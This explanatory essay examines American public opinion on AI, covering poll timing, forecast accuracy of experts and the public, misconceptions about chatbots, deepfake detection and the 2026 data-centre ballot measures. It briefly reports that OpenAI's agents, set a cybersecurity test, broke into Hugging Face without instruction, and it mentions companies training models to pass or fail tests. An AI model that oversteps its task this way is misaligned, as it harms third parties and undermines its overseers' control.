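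The Hugging Face attack can't explain the rise. It took place between 11 and 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. Annenberg had questioned about half its sample before the end of June and finished interviewing on 19 July. Even if a quarter of the sample had answered after the disclosure, opposition among those respondents would have had to jump from 49% to about 96% to produce the overall increase.

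The second wave therefore measured opinion almost entirely before the incidents. Comparing the spring figures with a poll from October risks attributing to the incidents a 12-point rise that had already happened. For the same reason, the local votes of November 2026, in which restrictions on data centres nearly always won, aren't good evidence that the incidents changed minds.

### What a later poll could show

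A poll taken after July could easily miss a real effect of the incidents on support for regulation. In the first wave, 83% of people who expected AI's impact to be very negative said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 57% of those who expected equal good and bad effects, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). If the incidents moved a tenth of the public from the second group to the first, and their views on regulation changed to match, overall support for more regulation would rise by only 2.6 points. To rule out chance in a new wave of the same size, the change would have to be almost five points, or nearly four if the wave surveyed the same people again.

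Another problem is that Annenberg asks whether the government has done "too little", so a new law could lower the figure even if people had become more afraid. The question also doesn't measure how much people care about regulation. An attack in July can't convert someone who already wanted regulation in March, but it might make her care enough to change her vote.

Voters would also have to decide whom to reward or punish for an AI incident. A flood can expose a bad governor, but the Hugging Face attack mostly exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards, and voters can't remove OpenAI's management. Many voters also saw little difference between the parties on AI. In the survey's first wave, respondents said whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better or worse than Donald Trump, and AI regulation drew the largest share of "about the same" answers, at 24%.

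Even a large change in opinion after July wouldn't show that the incidents caused it, because disputes over data centres and a midterm campaign were going on at the same time. Healy and Malhotra could compare counties that received relief with counties that didn't, but news of the Hugging Face attack was available to the whole country at once. A pollster could better test the effect by comparing people interviewed just before and just after the news broke, or by showing a random half of a sample an account of the attack. If concern rose more in Australia after the Medicare incident than in Canada, where the story mattered less, the incident would also be a more plausible cause.

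Any effect would also have to last. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By the middle of 2008, only 2% named flood and hurricane protection as their top concern. Asking for one priority instead of two explains part of the drop, but the drop is too large for that to explain all of it. After an earlier storm, Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government set out to improve the city's levees by 1978, then moved the date to 1991 and later to 2008. The work was still unfinished when Katrina hit in 2005.

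## Forecasts of AI progress by the public and by experts

A law on transformative AI has to be based partly on a guess about what AI will be able to do once the law applies. If the guess includes a date and a probability, people can check it later. Such forecasts are a fairly direct test of whether majority opinion about AI is accurate, and whether expert opinion is any more accurate.

A common way to score a forecast is to count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, subtract the probability the forecaster gave, and square the result. Lower scores are better. If you say there is a 90% chance of rain, you score 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it stays dry. If you always say 50%, you score 0.25 whether or not it rains.

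### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The rest were *superforecasters*, people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments were unusually accurate. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages of forecasting and debate, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

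The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that a comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. A participant with that score would have beaten only about 3% of the others. Voters as a whole would probably have done worse, since many have less education than this group.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the small differences between them could be due to chance. Individual members of both groups did no better than two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. The institute points out that many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly, which suits such rules. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten unlikely events a 10% chance and none of them happens. She is penalized 0.01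 for each event, while a forecast of no change receives no penalty, even if her caution was sensible.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecast. We would expect this benefit from Condorcet's theorem, because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. There was weak evidence that the median was more accurate than the no-change rule, but no evidence that it was more accurate than extrapolating the trend. If pooling helped the public by the same amount, the public's median would still be about 0.8 standard deviations less accurate than a typical participant's forecast.

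### Where the forecasters went wrong on AI

The participants' forecasts about AI were much less accurate than their overall scores suggest. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the results AI systems achieved on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
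| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% would have had a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% would have had 0.84, where lower is better. A forecast of 50%, which requires no knowledge of AI or mathematics, would have scored 0.25.

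The Olympiad result involved some luck. In *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that systems from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and that the sixth was far harder than anything AI had ever solved. If a second problem had been that hard, both companies would have missed gold and the 2.3% forecast would have looked reasonable. But Epoch AI also found the other five no harder than problems AI could already solve. So AI had reached roughly this standard before the contest, which the forecasters of 2022 had not expected either.

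The table shows something closer to one large mistake, shared by nearly all participants, than four separate failures. All four results came from better language models, and participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Both experts and superforecasters expected too much of climate technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had predicted 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made the experts more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.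 Their greater accuracy about AI may therefore come as much from enthusiasm for new technology as from knowledge of it.

Some forecasters did better over a shorter period. In an AI Digest survey that Epoch AI helped to analyse, 421 people, most of whom followed AI closely, predicted its progress during 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best system reached 40.7%. They overestimated progress on one coding test, predicting 88% when the result was 81%, and underestimated it on a cybersecurity test, predicting 62% when the result was 82%. One year is easier to predict than three, but these forecasts show that informed people don't always underestimate AI progress.

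They were less accurate about the world outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue (the current rate of income projected over a year) of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An out-of-date starting figure in the survey explains part of this error. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share of about 0.6%, so a politician relying on their forecast would have overestimated how much voters worried about AI.

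### Experts, superforecasters and the public since 2025

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which experts, superforecasters and members of the American public answer the same questions about AI. The panel has 339 experts, chosen because policymakers would be likely to consult them (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The public group has about 1,400 members, weighted to match the population, though many of them had been especially engaged in earlier research.

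The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from April and May 2026. One question used METR's *time horizon*, which measures AI by the length of the software tasks it can do. An 80% time horizon of three hours means AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person three hours.

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
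|---|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year the 80% time horizon reaches eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

Going by the median forecasts, most experts and superforecasters would have voted yes on whether AI would manage eight-hour tasks by 2033, while most of the public would have voted no.

The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast for the end of the year, and only 18 minutes below the experts' forecast and 24 minutes below the superforecasters'. All three forecasts were probably too low, but the public's was the furthest off.

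The public's two answers are also hard to reconcile. The public expected the increase from 1.5 hours to 3, which is one doubling, to take about eight months. They expected the increase from 3 hours to 8, which is less than one and a half doublings, to take at least ten years. Few people who had compared their two answers would predict such an abrupt slowdown, though it is possible. People probably chose a year that felt far away. The experts' answers have the same problem to a lesser degree, since the experts expected little more than one doubling to take more than three years.

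Earlier questions from the panel show similar errors. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the score at 94% by September 2026. In a survey from late 2025, experts expected AI to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was only five of 15 problems, so a few lucky answers could have changed the score a lot. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025.

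AI researchers' forecasts about mathematics may prove to have been much further off. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would first solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the seven, though full verification could take years. The panel's experts had been more open to the possibility, giving a median 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. But a quarter of them gave it more than 81%, and another quarter less than 30%.

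Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that the heads of AI companies came closest. By his account, what the company heads predicted would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18. He isn't a neutral judge, because he chose which forecasts to discuss and had argued in 2025 that AI might soon match humans, but he also says several of his own forecasts underestimated progress. Accuracy scores for the whole panel could settle the ranking, but the institute apparently hasn't published them.

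Cautious forecasts have been more accurate about the wider economy. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on national income or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. A voter who expected AI to change little in her own working life by 2026 may have been right, even if she badly underestimated how well AI would do on tests.

The groups also differed in how much they changed their minds. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panel members rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over those nine months the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, but the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. The gap between superforecasters and the public doubled. The public responded very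 little to developments that persuaded the superforecasters to raise their ratings, although Page and Shapiro thought public opinion responds sensibly to events.

Ordinary Americans seem to expect AI to be less powerful than experts do, and they are also less optimistic about its overall effect. In the spring survey, 42% of the public expected AI's effect on the country over 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. The public also thought AI-driven disasters were less likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the public's median probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 35%, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. In the following survey, described in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring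 Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the public also expected faster AI progress to prevent fewer deaths from disease than experts did.

### Why the public seemed to be ahead in 2018

An earlier survey found almost the opposite. In 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how likely it was that people would build "high-level machine intelligence" within 10, 20 and 50 years. The median answers, reported in *High-level machine intelligence*, were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. AI researchers had been far more cautious. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace and colleagues reported that researchers saw a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at all tasks within 45 years, or by about 2061.

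The public and the experts answered different questions, so the public's earlier forecasts don't necessarily mean that it saw what was coming first. Zhang and Dafoe's definition for the public, as the Future of Humanity Institute quotes it, required machines to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The researchers were asked about machines better than all humans at every task, which should take longer. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Zhang accepted that the definitions might explain some of the difference between the forecasts, but still thought the difference was quite large.

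The researchers' answers also depended heavily on wording. When Grace's team asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, the median answer was more than 70 years later than when it asked about every *task*, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Experts who had thought hard about the question should not have given such different dates.

Lack of thought probably also explains much of the public's answer. People who have no idea how likely something is often say 50%. The public's median for 2028 was 54%, with a quarter of respondents at 30% or lower and a quarter at 70% or higher. We would expect guesses to be spread this evenly around the middle of the scale. If they were guessing, respondents would have raised their numbers for 2038 and 2068 simply because more time makes any invention more likely. If the same people had been asked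 for a year instead of a probability, as respondents were in 2026, they might have named a distant one and seemed to expect slow progress.

If the 2018 answers had reflected insight, the public should still have been ahead of the experts in 2026, when the evidence for rapid progress was much stronger, but it was behind on most questions. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked similar groups about rapid, moderate and slow progress. According to the summary in Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the public and AI experts were both somewhat more open to rapid progress than superforecasters. Because the ordering changes so easily between surveys, it is poor evidence of insight in any of the groups.

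Carelessness doesn't fully explain why the public forecast slower AI progress. Murphy and colleagues separated members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies from those who had not, and neither group consistently expected faster progress than the other. People who are good at forecasting also seem to have had no special insight into AI.

Zhang and Dafoe's respondents gave a 54% chance that high-level machine intelligence would arrive by the end of 2028. That forecast will get a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.21 if it does and 0.29 if it doesn't. Both scores are close to the 0.25 someone would get by always saying 50%, so the respondents can't gain much credit either way.

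### Giving experts more say

A legislature choosing between the experts' median forecast and the public's should choose the experts'. Experts were far more accurate than an educated public in the 2022 tournament, and where AI has since progressed faster than the panel forecast, the public had usually predicted even slower progress. This supports part of Brennan's case for epistocracy, since people who knew more were right more often.

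But giving experts all the votes would not have corrected the shared error. Suppose a legislature in 2025 had wanted safety rules to start when AI could score 75% on FrontierMath, and had set the date by asking experts. They would have said 2030, so the rules would have started more than three years late. Using the public's forecast would have delayed them further. Asking another thousand experts would hardly have helped, because the experts' errors were correlated too.

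Deciding which experts should have the power is also hard. The tournament's experts beat superforecasters on AI but lost to them on climate technology, and by 2026 the superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks sooner than the experts did. The heads of AI companies may have the best recent record, but they raise money by promising rapid progress and would be subject to the rules. Even simple extrapolation, which did well in the tournament, depends on choosing a trend. Todd says his forecasts in early 2025 were too slow partly because he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of 2024 would last.

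Forecasters' track records have so far been little help in judging who is right about the most serious risks. In the tournament, people's accuracy on the 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was this century. An epistocracy could therefore select the experts who did best on such questions and still not know whether they were right about the chance of catastrophe.

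Legislators can avoid some of this by tying a rule to a measured ability instead of a date. A voter who expects AI to manage eight-hour tasks in 2037 and an expert who expects it in 2028 could both support a law that requires outside safety tests once AI can do them. The requirement would start when AI reached that ability, even if both forecasts were wrong. Someone would still have to choose the test, guard it against companies that train their models to pass or fail it, and replace it once scores are too high to show much further progress. FrontierMath, on which AI scores 94%, would already be a poor choice.

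## What people think AI systems are

Voters need some idea of what AI is now, even if they have no opinion about how fast it will improve. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a voter that the mayor once went to prison. She may blame a mistake in the chatbot's records, a careless programmer or the way such systems work, and each explanation suggests a different law.

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults how chatbots work. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a post on the education professor Punya Mishra's blog that analyzes their data, reports that 86% knew chatbots write text and answer questions. But when asked what a chatbot does when it gets a question, only 28% correctly said it guesses which words should come next. Another 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% said it follows a script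 of prewritten responses, and 6% said a human writes each answer.

### How a chatbot answers a question

The 28% were right. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. A computer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to make its predictions more accurate. Its makers then adjust the same numbers further, using examples of good answers and people's ratings. When someone asks a question, the model calculates how likely each possible next word is, the software picks one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

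For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia might give "Canberra" a 97% chance and "Sydney" 2%, so it would nearly always answer correctly without looking anything up. If its training text barely mentioned a subject, such as a small-town mayor, the most likely words may form a fluent but false sentence.

If everyone had guessed at random, each of the four answers would have received about 25% of responses. The right answer received barely more than that and the database answer received much more, so people's errors leaned in one direction and wouldn't cancel out in a vote. Using chatbots didn't help. Among regular users, 27% gave the right answer and 44% chose the database.

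People did somewhat better when asked how AI learns to write. About 39% knew that it learns from huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers wrote rules for it and 23% thought people typed in answers to millions of questions. Graduates, frequent users and younger people were more likely to be right. *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (The Next Web, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults, which found that 49% used chatbots. But the earlier results suggest that using them more won't teach people where the answers come from.

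The database answer is partly true, because many chatbots can search the web and pass what they find to the model, which uses it to write a reply. Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that "guessing words" is also incomplete. Companies build models into products that can use other software and feed the results back to the model. A coding agent that runs its own program, reads the error message and tries again is still predicting words at every step. A voter who learns that AI "just predicts words" and concludes that it can't do anything important may be further from the truth about transformative AI than one who thinks it uses a database.

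Mishra warns that people who think chatbots look up answers in a database will trust them too much. Only 51% of respondents picked the right meaning of "hallucination", the usual term for AI making things up, and Mishra takes this to mean that half the public doesn't know AI does so. Another survey suggests that most people do know this, even if they don't know the term. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. Only 40% said they knew what people mean when they say AI is hallucinating, but 74% agreed that AI might be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer. People tend to agree with survey statements, but 68% also *disagreed* with the statement that AI never makes things up if it has an internet connection.

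Another mistaken belief in the same survey may matter more for policy. About 42% agreed at least somewhat that generative AI systems (those that produce text, images or other content) "can only do what humans tell them to do", while 33% disagreed. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is hard to reconcile with that belief, because OpenAI had given its agents a cybersecurity test and had not told them to break into another company.

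### Whether machines have experiences

There is no agreed test for whether an AI system could feel anything. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences and 825 American adults. The survey defined subjective experience as having a point of view from which one perceives things and feels, for example, pleasure or pain. The table gives the median probability in each group.

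| AI systems with subjective experience | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Exist now (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| Will exist by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Will exist by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Will never exist | 10% | 25% |

The public was more likely than the researchers to say "never", but the two groups' forecasts did not otherwise differ significantly. People disagreed much more within each group than between them. The researchers' median estimate for 2024 was 1% but their mean was 12%, so some of them must have thought it fairly likely that AI already had experiences.

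The answers also depended on the form of the question. Some members of the public had to name the year by which the probability would reach 90%, and their median answer was 2075. Others had to give a probability, and they put it at only 60% by 2100. The first group's inability to answer "never" probably explains part of the difference, but people with settled views would have been more consistent.

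We can't call either group mistaken. AI researchers know how the systems work, but philosophers and neuroscientists still disagree about what produces experience in humans and animals, so technical expertise doesn't make someone an authority on the question. Both groups were also unsure whether people would be able to tell if an AI system had experiences, giving a median chance of 60%.

The two groups wanted different policies even though they made similar forecasts about when AI systems will have subjective experience. Among the public, 41% said developers should never choose to build such systems, compared with 17% of researchers. Two thirds of the public wanted governments to regulate them immediately, compared with 41% of researchers. The forecasts can't explain much of this gap. Beliefs about danger may explain more, since 59% of the public and 46% of researchers thought AI systems with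 subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it. Another possible reason is that a ban might damage researchers' careers.

A related belief is easier to test. Most of the public thought AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books, whereas no task on the list seemed to a majority of researchers to require it. Someone who shares the public's view and believes machines can't feel might therefore rule out AI judges. If she then saw an AI system do the job well, she might conclude that it can feel.

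### Genuine and fabricated media

Voters also have to decide which images, recordings and videos are real. In 2024 Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled the results of 56 papers on *deepfakes*, AI-made media that imitate real people or events. People identified them correctly about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 62% for audio, 57% for video and 53% for images, but none of these results was clearly better than guessing.

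More recent reviews reached similar conclusions. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) examined nine earlier studies of AI-made faces and concluded that untrained people were often close to chance at spotting the best ones. According to *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026), people were only slightly better than chance at detecting political deepfakes, even when researchers warned them or offered them incentives. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) cites several studies in which people overestimated their ability to spot fake videos, much as strong opponents of GM food overestimated their knowledge of it.

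*Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) reported a far more optimistic result. Participants rated short videos on a five-point scale from "Definitely computer generated" to "Definitely taken by camera". When a fake video was compared with a genuine one, the fake had the more suspicious average rating about 93% of the time, which was better than the automated detectors in the study.

Part of the difference may come from averaging. The researchers combined all the ratings of each video, so they measured a crowd's accuracy, not one viewer's. By Condorcet's formula, if 101 independent viewers are each right 57% of the time, their majority is right about 92% of the time. A voter watching a video alone doesn't get this benefit, and neither does a crowd if a fake deceives most people in the same way. Elizabeth Miller and colleagues found in 2023 that people judged AI-made white faces to be human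 more often than photographs of real white people, so a majority vote on those faces would have lowered accuracy.

The opposite error is to dismiss genuine material as fake. Suppose 1 in 100 of the videos a voter sees is fake, and she judges both real and fake videos correctly 57% of the time. Out of 10,000 videos, she would correctly reject 57 of the 100 fakes and wrongly reject 4,257 of the 9,900 genuine ones. Almost 99% of the videos she rejected would be real. Few people are this suspicious in everyday life, and in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* about 99% of the videos that participants called fake were fake, though they missed 29% of the fakes. But a campaign that taught people to doubt more, without making them better at telling real videos from fake ones, would make them more like the voter in the example.

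Politicians can take advantage of these doubts. In five experiments reported in 2024, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals and made-up responses from the politicians involved. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation won back some support when the evidence was a written report, but mostly failed to when the evidence was a video. The video result is encouraging, but the experiments took place before convincing AI video was widely available, and people may now find it easier to believe that a video is fake.

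### What people mean by "AI"

In 2025 an Ipsos poll found Americans almost evenly divided about AI, with 42% saying its benefits outweighed its drawbacks and 41% saying the opposite. Americans seemed much more negative in Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), a survey of 5,023 adults in which 50% were concerned about AI and only 10% were excited.

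Ipsos asked about "products and services using artificial intelligence", while Pew asked about feelings. A nurse who finds a chatbot useful for writing letters but worries about her children's jobs could give Ipsos a favourable answer and Pew an unfavourable one without contradicting herself.

For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the newsletter Second Raven put the Ipsos question to 500 American adults in October 2025 and had an AI interviewer ask what they were picturing. Most were thinking of tools like ChatGPT. Others pictured virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some pictured something futuristic that they had never used.

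The answers varied most with whether people considered only individuals or also society. Of the 64% who thought only about effects on individuals, 62% said the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. Of the 36% who also considered effects on society, such as lost jobs or privacy, 31% said the benefits were greater and 39% disagreed.

Second Raven concludes that this explains why the two polls conflict, but it can explain only part of the conflict. Even the people who considered society were far less negative than Pew's respondents, so the wording of the questions must matter too. Second Raven didn't repeat Pew's question, and its overall result (50% agreed and 20% disagreed) was quite different from Ipsos's. People who already disliked AI may also have been more likely to mention its effects on society when the interviewer asked them to explain.

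Pollsters add to the confusion by describing AI in different ways. Pew Research Center (2025) told people that AI learns tasks humans typically do, "for instance recognizing speech or pictures". Eom and colleagues gave a longer description that mentioned self-driving cars, music recommendations and military programmes, and said that some AI can replace humans for many tasks. The two descriptions probably brought different things to mind.

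*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that almost none dealt with artificial general intelligence, AI that could match humans at nearly any intellectual task. It also found that attitudes depend heavily on how AI is used. For example, people are more willing to accept AI that helps doctors make diagnoses than AI used for surveillance. If a poll finds that 70% of people want "AI" regulated, that is therefore weak evidence that they want any particular rule for the most powerful models, since many of them may have been thinking of facial recognition.

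### Knowledge and support for regulation

Lundgren and Tallberg also asked their respondents three factual questions, whose answers were face recognition, Anthropic and deepfakes. On a seven-point scale of agreement that AI requires regulation, people who got all three right scored 0.26 points higher than everyone else, after adjusting for factors such as age, education, income and country. The gap between people who saw AI as high-risk and those who saw it as low-risk was more than twice as large, at 0.63 points.

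Even if knowledge caused the whole 0.26-point difference, teaching everyone the answers would raise average support only from 5.28 to about 5.5, which is already the average in Britain. Knowledge may also have caused none of the difference, because carelessness alone could link quiz results to support for regulation. About 39% of respondents failed a check on whether they were reading the questions carefully, and someone who clicks at random will usually fail the quiz and, on average, report middling support for regulation.

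People who are more familiar with AI seem less likely to support regulating it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of June and July 2026, 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 70% of light users and 71% of non-users. Heavy users were also the least likely to say so in the spring. Using AI may reassure people, but people who aren't worried about AI may also use it more. Use is also a poor measure of knowledge. In the Searchlight survey, frequent users were more likely to know how AI learns to write, but regular users were no more likely than anyone else to know how a chatbot answers a question.

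Education is linked to support for both AI regulation and AI research, which doesn't fit a simple deficit model. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, more educated people were more in favour of regulation. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 61% of American graduates supported industry funding for AI research, compared with 39% of people with no education beyond high school.

Knowing about a law is also different from supporting it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed interviews with 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023. Interest in AI and looking for information about it best predicted whether people had heard of the EU's planned AI law. Their support for legal requirements for AI depended more on their politics and on whether they thought the EU's plan was too strict or too weak. Lundgren and Tallberg found no such link with political ideology,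 perhaps because they measured ideology by views on income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, while the German survey asked how people intended to vote.

All these studies compared people who already differed in many ways. In a fairer test, researchers would explain how language models work to a random half of respondents and then ask everyone about the same specific laws.

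### Policies that would and wouldn't change

People who misunderstand the technology can misjudge which policies would work. If chatbots looked up their answers in a database, the mayor with the invented prison record could demand that the company correct his entry. But a language model may have no entry to correct. The company would have to retrain the model, block the topic or make the chatbot check a reliable source, so a law that only gave people the right to correct a record would do little for him.

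The third of Americans who think programmers wrote rules for AI might reasonably expect a company to know what its system will do, and to find the faulty rule when something goes wrong. But training can produce behaviour that nobody wrote or intended. Understanding this gives people a stronger reason to support safety tests before a company releases a powerful model. Learning how AI is trained could also change their views on copyright, since people who don't know that AI learns from books have no reason to ask whether authors should be paid.

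People who realise how bad they are at detecting fakes should have more reason to support labels on AI-made media. The case for laws against fake sexual images doesn't depend on whether people can detect them, because such an image can humiliate someone even if everyone knows it is fake. There is no known error to correct in people's beliefs about whether AI systems have experiences, so legislators would have to decide whether to protect or ban systems that might have them while people still disagreed about the facts.

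Most of the demand for regulation would probably remain if people understood chatbots better. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58% expected AI to have a negative effect on jobs and 69% expected it to harm privacy. A translator who is afraid of losing her job to a chatbot won't feel safer after learning that it predicts words. Learning how language models work also wouldn't give people much reason to trust the government or companies. In the Pew survey reported by The Next Web, 67% didn't trust the government to regulate AI and 59% didn't trust companies with it.

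People who write rules can have these misconceptions too. Lin examined academic publishers' policies on AI and found two stating that language models "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". That claim is too broad to help an editor, who needs to know how reliably a system does a particular task. Lin also found guidance that confused the different places where an AI company may keep information, including the model itself, the current conversation and stored records of past conversations. A privacy law with the same confusion could give people the right to delete their old chats without removing what a newer model had learned from them.

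## The data centre votes of 2026

In 2026, Americans had few chances to vote on how companies train or test AI models, but many to vote on data centres. In April, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require voter approval before the city creates any tax-supported development district worth or costing more than about $10 million, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026). OpenAI and Oracle were already building a $15 billion data centre there. Krawczyk notes in *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026) that the rule came too late to affect it.

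In June, Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles, voted on a permanent ban on data centres. Early results showed 86% in favour (Baustin, 2026, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*). The ban's stated aims included protecting drinking water and preventing higher electricity and water rates, although the proposal that had alarmed residents was no longer going ahead.

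### Forty wins out of 41

On 3 November, communities in ten states voted on 41 local measures, and the industry's side lost 40 of them. Ohio held 21 of the votes. The table groups Ohio's measures by their effect, using the unofficial results in WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

| Effect of the vote in Ohio | Measures | Share of the vote against the industry's side |
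|---|---|---|
| Ban data centres above a power limit (7.5 megawatts in Urbana, 25 elsewhere) | 8 | 61–80% |
| Ban all data centres | 3 | 76–82% |
| Reverse the rezoning of land for one project | 4 | 79% or more |
| Add a zoning review for large developments | 2 | 53–60% |
| Require a citywide vote on large developments | 1 | 54.6% |
| Make developers guarantee promised jobs and taxes, and limit noise | 1 | 87% |
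| Reject a village's agreement with a developer | 1 | 82% |
| Advise a village not to allow data centres | 1 | 87% |

News reports often overstated how restrictive the measures were. Capital B, a news organisation, wrote that voters everywhere except Harwood, North Dakota, had banned construction or halted all planned facilities, but voters in Perry, Ohio, only set conditions on noise and tax breaks. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists outright bans in Urbana and Piqua, where voters had set power limits. The National Law Review points out that a 25-megawatt limit still allows what most people would think of as a normal data centre. It excludes the enormous ones that companies now build for AI, such as the 1.2-gigawatt data centre proposed in Cave City, Kentucky, which would use 48 times the limit.

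Trackers also disagree about how many measures there were. Ballotpedia counted 41 in 38 jurisdictions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Voters Weigh 41 Local Measures That Could Limit Data Center Growth* (2026), while the polling firm Redbud Consulting counted 45. There is no official list, so each tracker has to decide what to include. Redbud's tracker includes general rules on voter approval if campaigners wrote them to stop a data centre. It also has to work out which side each vote favours, because in some places "no" was the restrictive answer. Four of Ballotpedia's 41 measures concern a single data centre in Wilmington, Ohio, which held four referendums on four pieces of land for the project.

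Whichever count we use, these places weren't a random sample of American towns. Capital B reports that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so towns with an angry campaign were more likely to vote. The bans in Ohio may also have done better than the milder zoning reviews because the towns that proposed bans were the ones with a hated project nearby.

The exception was Harwood, a town of about 940 people, where 325 of 430 voters rejected a plan to require independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*). According to the man who led the campaign for the measure, a company had already started building a 160-acre data centre in the town, about three weeks after residents first heard of it.

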